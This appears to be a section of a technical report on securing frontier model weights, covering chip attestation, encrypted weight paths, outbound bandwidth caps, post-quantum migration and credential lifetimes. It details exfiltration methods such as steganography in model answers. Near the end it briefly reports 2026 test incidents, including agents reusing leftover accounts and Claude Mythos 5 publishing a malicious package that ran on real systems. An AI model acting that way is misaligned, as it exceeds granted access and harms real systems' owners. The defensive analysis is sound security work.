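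### Tying a signature to a known machine

The proposed remedy is to accept an attestation only if it comes from a registered machine in a known data centre. A machine's reply time gives a rough idea of its distance, but network delays make this unreliable, and satellite positioning needs extra hardware. Most proposals therefore rely on the data-centre operator to vouch for its machines.

The simplest way to check a chip's provenance is a public register. Each Intel server processor has an identifier that appears in its attestations. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that cloud providers publish the identifiers of the processors they host. A verifier then looks up the identifier from each attestation in the register. If a virtual machine moves to another server, the identifier in its attestations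 changes and the verifier has to check again. Other chip makers use different schemes. Even with a register, the customer still has to trust the provider to guard the hardware.

Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. This would let smaller hosting companies vouch for their machines as well as the largest clouds can. According to the forum post, the tools for using it had not shipped, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

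An alliance called Proof of Cloud instead has witnesses confirm in person that a provider controls a machine. That helps if an operator refuses to sign, but it is slow because someone has to check every processor.

A register identifies the processor but doesn't show what the host underneath the TEE is running. A paper that shares the alliance's name tries to add this. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, combine the processor's attestation with a signature from the server's trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip. The version for a rented physical server works as follows:

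1. The data-centre operator certifies the identity key of each server's TPM.
2. As the server starts, the TPM records the host's firmware and software.
3. The host's software creates a signing key that works only while this record matches an approved state, and the TPM signs a statement that covers the new key.
4. The TEE puts a hash of the new public key into its own attestation.
5. The verifier checks that both signatures are fresh and valid, that the hash matches, and that the two chips report consistent measurements.

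The design aims to stop an attacker from running the TEE on one machine while a legitimate machine elsewhere supplies the TPM's signature. An implementation on Google's cloud with Intel processors added little delay. The design also has a mathematical proof that it works even if an attacker controls all the host's software.

The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail made such forgery possible. An attacker with a processor key extracted at home could, in principle, rent a server in a real data centre and put the hash of that server's signing key into a false attestation. The verifier would then receive two valid signatures that appeared to belong together. To catch this, it would also need a register of which processor is in the same server as which TPM, so the two proposals are much stronger together.

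Even the combination has gaps:

| Case | Does the check catch it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A server in the attacker's own building | Yes, because the processor is not on the register | Nothing more for this case |
| Someone extracts a processor's key during delivery, and the server then joins the register | Partly, since the attacker also needs a fresh signature involving that server's TPM | Reset the processor's identity on arrival, before registering it |
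| Someone hides an interposer in the server before delivery | No | Open and inspect every server |
| An insider spends 15 minutes alone with a registered server | No | Locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works alone |
| Someone sells or moves a registered server | Only if the operator has removed it from the register | Erase the keys and remove the entry before the server leaves |

The reset works by giving a processor a new identifier, so a signature under the old one no longer matches the register. It does nothing about a device that is still in the server. Revocation withdraws a key that someone has already exposed, but it helps only once the owner knows about the theft.

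The remedy also relies on the operator's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own customers' hardware. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker on ordinary cloud machines, where the provider controls both the TPM's software and the certificates. Their economic argument is reasonable for a company, but an employee who takes a bribe has different incentives. The argument is also less reassuring for weights that a state might spend $1 billion to steal. According to the forum post, a government may also be able to compel an operator's help in secret, without sending anyone to touch a server.

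A developer that owns its weight enclave can check provenance more thoroughly than a cloud customer. It can inspect each server on arrival and record its accelerators, processor, TPM and rack, with two people signing the entry. The key service would then accept only these recorded devices, rather than any device the chip maker has produced. This costs very little compared with the hardware. According to the forum post, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had a similar restriction on who could operate its machines or began to impose one.

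### Nobody can fully verify a modern chip

Even with registers and inspections, no buyer can know what is inside an accelerator. The chip contains tens of billions of transistors, its design is secret, and examining it thoroughly destroys it. A chip with a backdoor added at the factory would still arrive with a valid certificate, pass the acceptance tests and be installed in its assigned rack.

This objection is correct, but limited. Rezabek and colleagues exclude supply-chain attacks from their proof, and the SL5 draft acknowledges that a factory backdoor bypasses everything else. Better evidence may eventually come from research described in the forum post, on open chips that people could inspect without destroying them and on a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical variations instead of storing it. The signing chip work alone will take four years. Until then, developers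 have to limit the damage a single compromised chip can do.

One way to reduce the risk from a backdoored chip is to use several suppliers, but whether this helps depends on how the chips are arranged. Suppose each of two makers independently has a 1 percent chance of shipping a backdoor (an illustrative figure). If an attacker has to defeat both chips to get the secret, the risk falls to 0.01 percent. If each chip holds the whole secret, so that defeating either one is enough, the risk rises to 1.99 percent, about twice the risk of buying from one maker.

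The SL5 draft uses the helpful arrangement for links between facilities, where traffic has to pass through two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier. It counts suppliers as different if different companies make the devices, so two brands with the same chip inside would apparently qualify. Even different chips may come from one factory or contain circuits licensed from one designer. As with custodians who share an employer, a common cause could easily make a joint failure more likely than the multiplied percentages suggest.

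Developers can apply the same idea to the master key by splitting it among security modules from three makers and requiring any two to use it. The chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.03 percent on the same assumptions, and the service keeps running if one module fails. But if a single module rebuilds the key before using it, compromising that module is enough to expose the key. Some cryptographic schemes avoid this by having each module do part of the decryption, so the whole key never exists in one place.

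This doesn't extend to the accelerators, because they have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Some methods can compute on data that no single machine can read, but according to the forum post, they add a lot of delay and network traffic, which makes them impractical for a model of this size today. Using accelerators from two makers would also require rewriting software and would expose part of the weights to each. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the market may limit the choice of supplier, and they ask for compensating measures but don't specify any.

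A cheaper measure is to encrypt each accelerator's share of the weights under a separate key. If one key encrypted the whole file, a single hostile accelerator could leak it in about 26 milliseconds at 10 kilobits per second, and anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could then read all of it. With six keys, a single hostile accelerator can expose only its own sixth of the model, about 167 gigabytes, which would take more than four years to send over the same link.

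Separate keys help much less if the maker put the same backdoor in all six accelerators, since each could leak its own key in a fraction of a second. The encrypted file should therefore stay in the enclave too, even though it looks useless to a thief. The cap on outgoing data remains the best protection against chips that nobody can verify, because it limits how many weights can leave even if every accelerator is compromised. The device that enforces the cap also contains chips, but it is far simpler than an accelerator, and a developer can connect two from different makers in series.

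## Protecting the links that weights travel over

The one-terabyte weight file travels from storage to an accelerator's compute cores through a network, the memory of an ordinary computer and a bus inside that computer. This route is called the weight path. Anyone who can read the file where it is unencrypted does not need to steal a key or forge an attestation.

### From the disk to the compute cores

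Each hop has its own kind of encryption, and most kinds leave the weights readable somewhere.

| Hop | Usual protection | Where the weights can still be readable |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Disk or file encryption | The storage server's memory, if the server decrypts the file before sending it |
| Data-centre network | Transport encryption (TLS or IPsec) or link-layer encryption (MACsec) | The machines at both ends and, with MACsec alone, every switch in between |
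| Host memory | Memory encryption by the host processor's TEE | The host processor, and all of the host's memory if it has no TEE |
| Bus to the accelerator | Bus encryption, such as PCIe IDE | The chips at both ends of the bus |
| Links between accelerators | Encryption built into the accelerators | Each accelerator's memory and compute cores |
| Links between sites | Network encryptors at each site's boundary | Equipment between the encryptor and the servers |

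Transport encryption protects data between two machines without trusting anything in between. The best-known example is TLS (Transport Layer Security), which also protects web pages. Link-layer encryption protects one cable at a time. The device at one end encrypts the data and the device at the other end decrypts it, so an attacker who taps the cable can't read the data, but one who compromises a switch can read all the data passing through it.

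Inside the server, the accelerator usually plugs into a standard bus called PCIe. PCIe's optional encryption, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), works only if the devices at both ends support it. The interposer attacks of 2025 showed that host memory is a weak point even with a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Encrypting each hop or the whole path

If the storage server decrypts the file and sends it through four switches, the weights are readable in the storage server, each switch and the host, even with MACsec on every cable. An attacker who controls any one of these six devices can read the weights before they reach an accelerator.

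End-to-end encryption removes all six, because only the accelerator decrypts:

1. A machine inside the enclave splits the file into numbered chunks and encrypts each one with the file's key. It adds a tag to each chunk, a short value that only someone with the key can compute.
2. The storage server, the switches and the host pass the encrypted chunks along.
3. The accelerator obtains the key after attestation, as set out in the trust chain.
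4. It checks each chunk's number and tag, then decrypts the chunk inside its own protected memory.

The numbers and tags are needed because encryption alone would not stop someone from swapping two chunks or replaying one from an older version of the model. AES-GCM, the most common method that produces such tags, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes per message, so the terabyte needs at least 15 messages, each with a different starting value. If a developer encrypted two versions of a model with the same key and starting values, an eavesdropper could combine the two encrypted files to cancel out the encryption and learn where the weights differ. Using a new key for each version avoids this.

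Thiergart and colleagues require both end-to-end encryption and encrypted links between accelerators. The links need their own encryption because end-to-end encryption of the original file does not protect data that accelerators exchange after decrypting or computing it, including intermediate results and, in some setups, pieces of the weights.

Designs with two TEEs fall a little short of end-to-end encryption, because the weights are still readable in the host processor's TEE.

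### What confidential computing costs

*The Chronos Vulnerability* (Narayan, Singh and Baskar, 2026) cites measurements by Chrapek and colleagues of how much a TEE slows a model down. Throughput fell by only about 2 percent for models such as Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. But delays grew by 20 to 100 percent when the server's memory layout and bus encryption were badly configured. These figures are second-hand and for a much smaller model than the one in the running example, so they are a rough guide at best.

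Once the weights are in the accelerator's memory, little more than text has to cross the bus, so encrypting the traffic adds little overhead. The overhead grows when data keeps moving between the host and the accelerator. In a server with two processors, it grows further if the data is in memory attached to the processor farther from the accelerator, because the data then takes a longer route.

Loading is a one-off cost. If six accelerators each receive a sixth of the file at 50 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes a little over three seconds. If encryption cut the speed to a tenth, it would take about 33 seconds, which hardly matters for a model that then runs for weeks. (Both speeds are illustrative.)

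A 2 percent loss of throughput would still cost a company that spends $1 billion a year on running models about $20 million a year in extra computing. That seems a modest price for protecting weights that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Training across thousands of accelerators is a harder case because they exchange data constantly, and the figures for a single 70-billion-parameter model are of little use for estimating the loss there.

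### Links between sites

Under the SL5 rules, the weights of a covered model should never cross a network link between sites. Staff carry them on encrypted drives instead. Moving one terabyte by car in three hours is equivalent to using a link of about 740 megabits per second. The drives bypass the cap on outgoing data, so they need their own safeguards. Links between sites still carry research code, questions and answers, and less dangerous models.

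Thiergart and colleagues require at least two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers, at each end of a link that carries weights between sites. The inner device encrypts the traffic, the outer device encrypts it again, and two matching devices at the other site remove both layers. An attacker who takes over the outer encryptor sees only traffic that the inner one has already encrypted. Different administrators should run the two devices, because someone with the passwords to both could switch off both.

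Each encryptor also needs validation to at least Level 3, the third of four levels in FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A Level 3 device must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens its cover, and it must identify each operator individually. Validation does not show that the company has configured the device properly.

The NSA certifies stronger encryptors, called Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 devices are good enough against the most capable states. They also don't know whether any long-distance link can withstand such a state, even with several encryptors in series.

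For shorter distances, the SL5 draft requires a protected distribution system, which is conduit and other physical protection that makes a cable hard to reach and helps reveal tampering. The usual rules for secure government facilities require this only for unencrypted traffic. Thiergart and colleagues extend it to all weight-enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, including encrypted traffic between buildings, because keeping attackers away from a cable also prevents them from recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later.

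Two encryptors in series make a link less reliable, because the link should shut down if either one fails. If each encryptor works 99.9 percent of the time, a link with two at each end is down for about 35 hours a year. A second, identical link would cut that to under ten minutes if failures were independent, but it would take eight encryptors instead of four. The SL5 draft lists this kind of backup as an open question.

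### When both encryptors share a flaw

Thiergart and colleagues take the two-supplier requirement from the NSA's "Rule of Two", which comes from a programme for protecting classified information with commercial products. The reasoning is that every commercial device has flaws, but two devices from different makers are unlikely to have exploitable flaws at the same time.

As with chips from two makers, the full benefit depends on the flaws being independent. Reliability engineers use a simple model for cases where they are not. It assumes that a fraction β of each device's risk p (1 percent in the table below) comes from a cause the two devices share:

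P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)<sup>2</sup>

| Share of the risk with a common cause (β) | Chance that both encryptors fail | Improvement over one encryptor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | About 50 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | About 9 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | About 2 times |

Even a small shared risk removes most of the benefit of a second encryptor. If a tenth of the risk is common to both devices, the second one makes the link about nine times safer instead of a hundred times.

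Buying the two encryptors from different suppliers helps protect against the flaws Thiergart and colleagues name, which are those in one company's firmware, hardware, key management or handling of protocols. But the two suppliers very probably use the same mathematics. If both encryptors agree on their keys with the same elliptic curve (a common basis for public-key cryptography), an advance against that curve defeats both.

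A company that owns both sites can have staff carry secret keys to each site by hand and load them into one of the two encryptors, which then no longer depends on public-key mathematics. This would be unmanageable for a website with millions of visitors, but it is practical for a link between two buildings with known equipment at each end.

In the text accompanying this control, NIST warns that using different technologies also adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. A single encryptor that staff understand well may be better than two if the second is badly configured.

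### Limiting what can leave

Encryption protects weights from people outside the path, but an attacker who controls a machine that can decrypt them could still send them out. The outbound limit is meant for this case, because copying a file of S bytes over a link of B bits per second takes at least 8S/B seconds.

In the table below, one answer from the model uses 1.6 kilobits per second, which assumes 50 tokens per second at four bytes each.

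| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Answers the link can carry at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 6.25 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 62,500 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 625 |
| 100 kbit/s | 926 days | 62 |

If a thief copies the file at 100 kilobits per second and the developer catches them after 30 days, they will have taken about 32 gigabytes, or 3 percent of it. That portion is of little use without the rest, and the model may well be out of date before the copy is complete.

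The limit has to be in hardware, since an attacker who controls the enclave's servers could raise a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for bandwidth accounting and monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden messages, with the hardware limit as the backstop if these measures all fail. NIST's text for the control also calls for regular tests in which the company tries to get data out.

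A thief could need less time than the table shows. Rounding each weight from one byte to half a byte would halve the time, usually with only a modest loss of quality. If a developer keeps the same model in three enclaves, a thief who controls all three can take a third of the file from each, which cuts 926 days to 309. The developer should therefore set a single limit that covers all outgoing links and all copies of a model.

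Thiergart and colleagues give no number for the bandwidth limit, because it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker, but they suggest ways to work within a low one. For example, 1,000 AI agents writing continuously for researchers outside the enclave, at 1.6 kilobits per second each, would need 1.6 megabits per second. At that rate, the weights could be copied out in 58 days. If nine tenths of the text is the models' reasoning and the enclave removes it before sending the answers, the limit can fall to 160 kilobits per second, and copying the weights would take 579 days. The models could also send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

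### When the public uses the model

This arrangement doesn't work for a popular chatbot. Sending answers to a million people at the same time takes about 1.6 gigabits per second, and a link that fast could carry the weights out in 83 minutes. Compressing the text would allow a limit several times lower, but it would have to be thousands of times lower for the theft to take years. Spreading the traffic over many data centres doesn't help much either if each one holds a full copy of the weights.

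The SL5 draft largely avoids the problem because it expects the most valuable models to work mainly on the company's own research. Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth, but because it also serves the public, it presumably has to allow far more outgoing traffic than an SL5 enclave would, so much of the protection must come from monitoring.

The alternative is to check that outgoing traffic contains only the model's answers. Raw weights would be easy to spot because they look nothing like text. A careful thief would hide them in the choice of words, a technique called steganography. For instance, the server could write "large" for a 0 and "big" for a 1. If each token hid one bit, a million simultaneous answers would leak 50 megabits per second, and the whole file would take about 44 hours to send.

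A developer could detect a server that alters the model's answers by running the model again on the same questions. A language model normally chooses each token at random from a list of likely ones. If the server has to use random numbers that someone else picked and recorded, a second machine with the same weights and the same question should produce the same answer. Rerunning a random 1 percent of answers would be enough to catch a server that altered many of them. If it altered 500, the chance of missing them all is less than 1 percent.

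The match is not perfect, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and an honest server will sometimes choose a different token. A thief could hide data in those differences. If the thief could hide one bit in every 100 tokens, stealing the file would take 185 days instead of 44 hours. This example is illustrative, and the real figure depends on how closely two machines can be made to agree.

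The thief would also have to collect the answers, either by tapping the outgoing link or by opening many accounts. But the checking machine adds a new risk because it also needs the weights, so it belongs in an enclave too. An attacker who controlled both machines could also make their results match.

### The NSA's notice of 2 December 2026

All of these encrypted links, except those with hand-carried keys, depend on public-key cryptography to agree on keys. The NSA's notice about the AI companies' undisclosed discoveries is therefore relevant to nearly the whole path. In it, the agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

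This urgency is consistent with the calmer joint statement of the same day if the danger is real but limited to a few attackers. *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, takes roughly this view. Mozilla was not told what the discoveries are, but understands that there has been a substantial advance, requiring no quantum computer, against at least one widely used public-key system. Its engineers assume that well-resourced states may now be able to break such a system, which would be an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. Frontier weights are an obvious example.

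Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, has tried to work out which system it is. He noticed that the NSA's list of algorithms to find and mark as unapproved includes 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 and the related signature method EdDSA, but not the older RSA system. He concluded that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, according to Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*.

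This is an inference from a list, as Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* points out, and the NSA has not confirmed it. Xataka also reports Ryan Hurst's objection that the NSA dropped P-256 in 2015 and no one ever confirmed an attack. That precedent would not explain why EdDSA is on the list now. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had been briefed, and he told people to worry about everything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Until someone publishes the details, developers should probably treat 256-bit curves as the most doubtful and the rest as due for replacement.

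Quantum computers are a separate reason to move. Valsorda, in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, describes a Google paper that sharply lowered the estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break these curves. The attack would take minutes on some designs, though no such computer exists yet.

There is some doubt about the replacements too. Two days before the notice, Anthropic published a new approach to some of the mathematics behind lattices, which the main post-quantum standards rely on. An unreleased Claude model had found the approach. A US official said the NSA's warning was about a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run, but that its method breaks nothing in practice. Outside cryptographers who reviewed the work agreed that a practical attack was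 very far off and advised organisations to keep migrating, as Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports.

One of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, recommended hybrid schemes that combine several systems. In a typical hybrid, two machines agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and on another with ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for key agreement. They then hash both into the key they use:

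K = H(K<sub>curve</sub> ‖ K<sub>ML-KEM</sub>)

An attacker has to recover both secrets to get the key, so the link stays secure if only one of the two systems is broken. This applies the Rule of Two to the mathematics, a protection that two encryptors from different suppliers may not provide.

### Recorded traffic and forged signatures

Public-key cryptography lets two machines on the weight path agree on a secret key, and it lets one machine prove its identity with a signature. A break in the cryptography would affect these two uses very differently.

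An attacker who records an encrypted weight file and the exchange in which the accelerator received its key can decrypt the file later if they find a way to break the key agreement. In an earlier release on quantum computing, the NSA warned that this would be especially damaging for information that has to stay secret for a long time. Weights mostly don't need to stay secret that long. If a model's value to a thief halved every year, about 3 percent of it would remain after five years.

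However, research ideas and users' conversations may travel over the same links and can stay sensitive for longer. If Mozilla's assumption is right, a state might also have to wait less than five years, or not at all.

A forged signature is useful only at the time of the attack, but it can give the attacker the entire model. Someone who could forge the chip maker's signature could obtain the file's key by posing as an accelerator that does not exist. A forged firmware signature could let an attacker put hostile code on genuine accelerators. Forgery is the greater danger for weights that become outdated quickly.

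A forger, like an attacker who has extracted a key from a genuine chip, still has to reach the key service, which is much harder in a weight enclave than in a rented cloud. Checking devices against a register of known ones would also rule out an invented device.

The industry has largely tackled these problems in the opposite order. Most of the traffic Cloudflare handles already uses ML-KEM, while post-quantum signatures lag behind, according to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. Xataka reports a test of 40 well-known websites in which 37 used post-quantum encryption, none used post-quantum signatures and 16 signed with P-256. That order made sense as long as forging a signature required a machine that nobody had. US targets still follow it, with encryption due by 2030 and authentication by 2031.

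### Changing the algorithms

The NSA's advisory on post-quantum migration starts with an inventory of where an organisation uses cryptography, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. It then calls for new certificate authorities and roots of trust, reissued certificates, and re-signed software and firmware. It advises isolating and monitoring systems that cannot be upgraded. The advisory is for national security systems and defence companies. The White House memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) had already directed federal agencies in June to migrate their own systems in order of priority. AI companies can follow the same steps, though they are not required to.

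The developer can easily switch key agreement on the weight path to a hybrid method without waiting for anyone else, because it controls both the key service and the software on the accelerators. Ordinary TLS connections need version 1.3, the only version for which the hybrid methods are specified. The NSA says that upgrading a server often takes only a configuration change. Upgrading the network encryptors depends on their suppliers, and a device with new algorithms may need a new FIPS validation before the SL5 rules allow it.

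The size of post-quantum signatures, a common complaint, is irrelevant when sending model weights. In Cloudflare's comparison, a signature takes 2,420 bytes with the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard, and 64 bytes with Ed25519, a common form of EdDSA. The difference matters to a website that sends several signatures to every visitor, but a dozen of these ML-DSA signatures add only about 29 kilobytes to a one-terabyte transfer. ML-DSA-87, the larger version that the NSA requires, would make no noticeable difference either.

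Hardware is the main obstacle to adopting quantum-resistant algorithms, because accelerators verify firmware with keys and algorithms that the maker built in. The NSA warns that these may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime and that buying the wrong devices could mean replacing them later, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An AI company could put the same condition in its accelerator contracts.

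For accelerators it already owns, a developer can add a check that does not rely on public-key signatures. When a server arrives, staff could install a small security module containing a random secret that is also stored in the key service. Before releasing a key, the service would send the module a random number, and the module would reply with a hash of the number and the secret. Someone who could forge every signature in the chain would still not know the secret. The check shows only that a registered module is present, so the developer would still need attestation, and would have to attach the module so that nobody could move it to another machine.

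## Credential lifetimes: what a short life limits

An attacker with a stolen credential can log in even if every link is encrypted. A credential is a token, certificate or key that grants access, and its lifetime is the time from issue to expiry. If the lifetime is short, a stolen credential soon stops working even when nobody notices the theft. The NIST draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), written for US agencies and their cloud providers, recommends that access tokens generally last no more than one hour.

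### Four different periods

People often confuse the credential lifetime with three other periods. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Period | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential lifetime | From issue to expiry of one token or certificate | 1 hour |
| Session length | From one login until the person has to log in again | 10 hours |
| Key rotation period | How long the owner uses a key before replacing it | 30 days |
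| Lifetime of the issuing key | How long other systems accept credentials signed with that key | 30 days and 1 hour |

A session can last much longer than the access tokens it uses. By default, access tokens on one of AMD's AI platforms expire after five minutes, according to AMD's *Session Lifetime*. But the user's software keeps getting new ones with a longer-lived refresh token until ten hours have passed or the user has been idle for 30 minutes. Someone who takes over the session early could therefore use it for most of those ten hours.

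The time in the last row is slightly longer than the rotation period because a token signed just before the switch has to work until it expires. Other systems must therefore accept the old key for one more token lifetime, and anyone who stole it can keep forging tokens during that time. If tokens lasted 90 days, a thief could use a stolen key for 120 days.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend replacing a signing key at least every 30 days if a cloud provider uses it for several customers, every three months if the provider uses it for one customer, and every year if an organisation runs the system on its own premises. These limits depend much more on how many organisations share a key than on what the key protects. A year seems too long for a key that can grant access to frontier weights, even on the developer's own premises.

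### Standing access and access for one task

An engineer with standing access can open the weight storage at any time, whereas one with per-task access requests permission for a particular job and loses it when the job ends.

If an engineer needs the storage for ten two-hour jobs a year, per-task access is open for 20 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.2 percent. An attacker who takes over the account can wait for the next job, but if the jobs are evenly spaced, the wait averages about 18 days. That gives the security team time to find the intruder.

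If software can renew a one-hour token indefinitely without anyone's approval, the token's owner still has standing access, so a short lifetime alone doesn't create per-task access.

### How a program gets its credential

A program can't log in with a hardware key as a person can. If the developer stored a password in the program's files instead, that password would be the kind of long-lived secret that short-lived credentials are meant to replace.

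SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives running programs, or workloads, an identity without a stored password. For the program that loads the one-terabyte file, it would work like this:

1. The program connects to an identity service on its own machine. It doesn't supply a password.
2. The service works out which program is asking. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, does this by inspecting information from the operating system's kernel, according to SPIFFE's *Working with SVIDs*.
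3. The service sends the program its name, a private key, a short-lived certificate and the public keys it needs to check other programs' certificates.
4. The program proves its identity to the storage server with the certificate and private key.
5. The program keeps its connection to the identity service open and receives a new certificate before the old one expires.

Every update contains the complete current set of credentials. If a certificate is missing from the latest update, the program should stop using it.

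The second step is only as reliable as the operating system, because someone who controls the kernel can pass off one program as another. In a weight enclave, the issuer should therefore require an attestation from the machine before giving it any identities. In the third step, the program receives its private key unencrypted, so an intruder who compromises the program can copy the key and use it elsewhere until the certificate expires.

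### Tying a token to a device

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. SPIFFE recommends certificates instead where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it. A certificate is useless without its private key, which is never sent to the other server.

An issuer can give a token similar protection by binding it to a device:

1. The device creates a key pair in a security chip that never releases the private key.
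2. The issuer puts a hash of the public key in the token and signs the token.
3. The device signs each request, including the time and a unique number, with the private key.
4. The server checks both signatures, that the hash matches the device's public key, and that the request is new.

Someone who copies the token can't produce the signature in step 3. Malware on the device can still misuse the chip, as it can with a hardware login key, but the attacker then has to keep working through that device, where the company is more likely to notice.

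### Credentials for AI agents

Existing guidance covers AI agents only loosely. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that a company whose software uses refresh tokens also register the software's device and look for signs of theft. The consultancy KPMG reports that guidance specific to AI agents is still to come. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, written for research organisations, excludes two common ways of using agents: delegation over several steps, and long sessions in which the user is present only at the start.

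The test incidents of 2026 suggest some rules in the meantime:

- Each run should have its own credential, limited to its task. Many of OpenAI's tests shared one.
- A program outside the sandbox should hold the credential and add it to requests that the rules allow. An agent can't post a credential to a message board if it never sees it. SPIFFE already has an interface through which a broker can obtain identities for programs it represents.
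- The credential should stop working when the run ends, and so should any account created during the run. AISI's later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.
- If an agent starts other agents, their credentials should allow no more than its own and expire no later.

Issuing so many credentials is not a serious burden. If 1,200 agents each needed a new one every hour, the issuer would have to produce one every three seconds.

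An agent can also do a lot in one hour. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about that time. A developer should therefore limit the number and kind of requests an agent can make, as well as how long its credential lasts.

### Exposure from a stolen credential

Let L be a credential's lifetime and D the delay between its theft and when the developer revokes it. If the theft happens at a random point in the credential's lifetime, the time left before expiry is equally likely to be anything from zero to L.

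If D is longer than L, the credential always expires first, after L/2 on average. If D is shorter, there are two cases. With probability (L − D)/L, the credential has more than D left, and the thief can use it for the whole of D. With probability D/L, it has less than D left, and the thief gets D/2 on average. The expected exposure is therefore:

E = D(L − D)/L + D<sup>2</sup>/(2L) = D − D<sup>2</sup>/(2L) if D ≤ L

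E = L/2 if D > L

In April 2026, contractors used a key to reach one of Anthropic's models for roughly two weeks, so 14 days is a realistic delay.

| Lifetime | Expected exposure if D is 14 days | Expected exposure if nobody ever notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.7 days | 183 days |
| 90 days | 12.9 days | 45 days |
| 14 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

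Cutting a credential's lifetime from a year to 90 days shortens a thief's access by less than a day on average if the developer catches the theft in two weeks. Most of the benefit comes once the lifetime is shorter than the time it takes to notice a theft. A developer that doesn't know how long it would take to notice a theft should assume it would take a long time.

Real thefts don't happen at random moments. A thief who intercepts a token as the issuer sends it can use it for its full lifetime, which is up to twice the average in the table. But a key left in an old code file has probably expired by the time somebody finds it.

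### When expiry comes too late

Half an hour is still long enough to steal the weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, which can copy them in about 13 minutes. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has at least 13 minutes left 78 percent of the time. A five-minute token would expire during the copy, but this helps only if the storage server ends the transfer at expiry, rather than checking the token only at the start.

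Over a slow link of 100 kilobits per second, a thief can take only 22.5 megabytes in half an hour, or about 0.002 percent of the file. Short lifetimes therefore protect weights much better when the enclave also caps outgoing data. They don't help if the thief already has the encrypted file and uses the half hour to obtain its decryption key, because the thief can still decrypt that copy after the token expires.

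Expiry also fails to stop an intruder who can renew. If q is the chance that a thief can keep getting new credentials until the developer cuts them off, and D is longer than L, the expected exposure becomes:

E = qD + (1 − q)L/2

With a 10 percent chance of renewal, a 14-day delay and one-hour tokens, the expected exposure is about 34 hours instead of half an hour. Cutting the token lifetime to five minutes would reduce the exposure by only about 25 minutes. In this case, protecting renewal matters far more than shortening token lifetimes. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest that high-assurance systems may require a new login instead of automatic renewal, and use single-use tokens for high-risk applications.

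### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

An attacker who steals the issuer's signing key can forge tokens and doesn't need to steal or renew them. In May and June 2023, a group linked to China forged tokens with a Microsoft signing key and used them to read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

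Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It rotated keys for its consumer accounts by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to this process. Nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active. A separate flaw let the consumer key also sign tokens for company and government accounts.

The State Department discovered the intrusion using a log that Microsoft sold at the time only with a more expensive licence. When the board published its findings, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. It suspected a link to the group's intrusion into Microsoft's network between April and August 2021, but had no specific evidence. If Microsoft had retired the key on time, the key would already have been useless by the time of that 2021 intrusion.

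The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for old keys. It recommended automatic rotation, for example every month. Frequent rotation would limit the damage from one theft, but a thief who could repeat the theft could also take the next key. Microsoft didn't know how the group got the first key, so it couldn't be sure that it had fixed the weakness.

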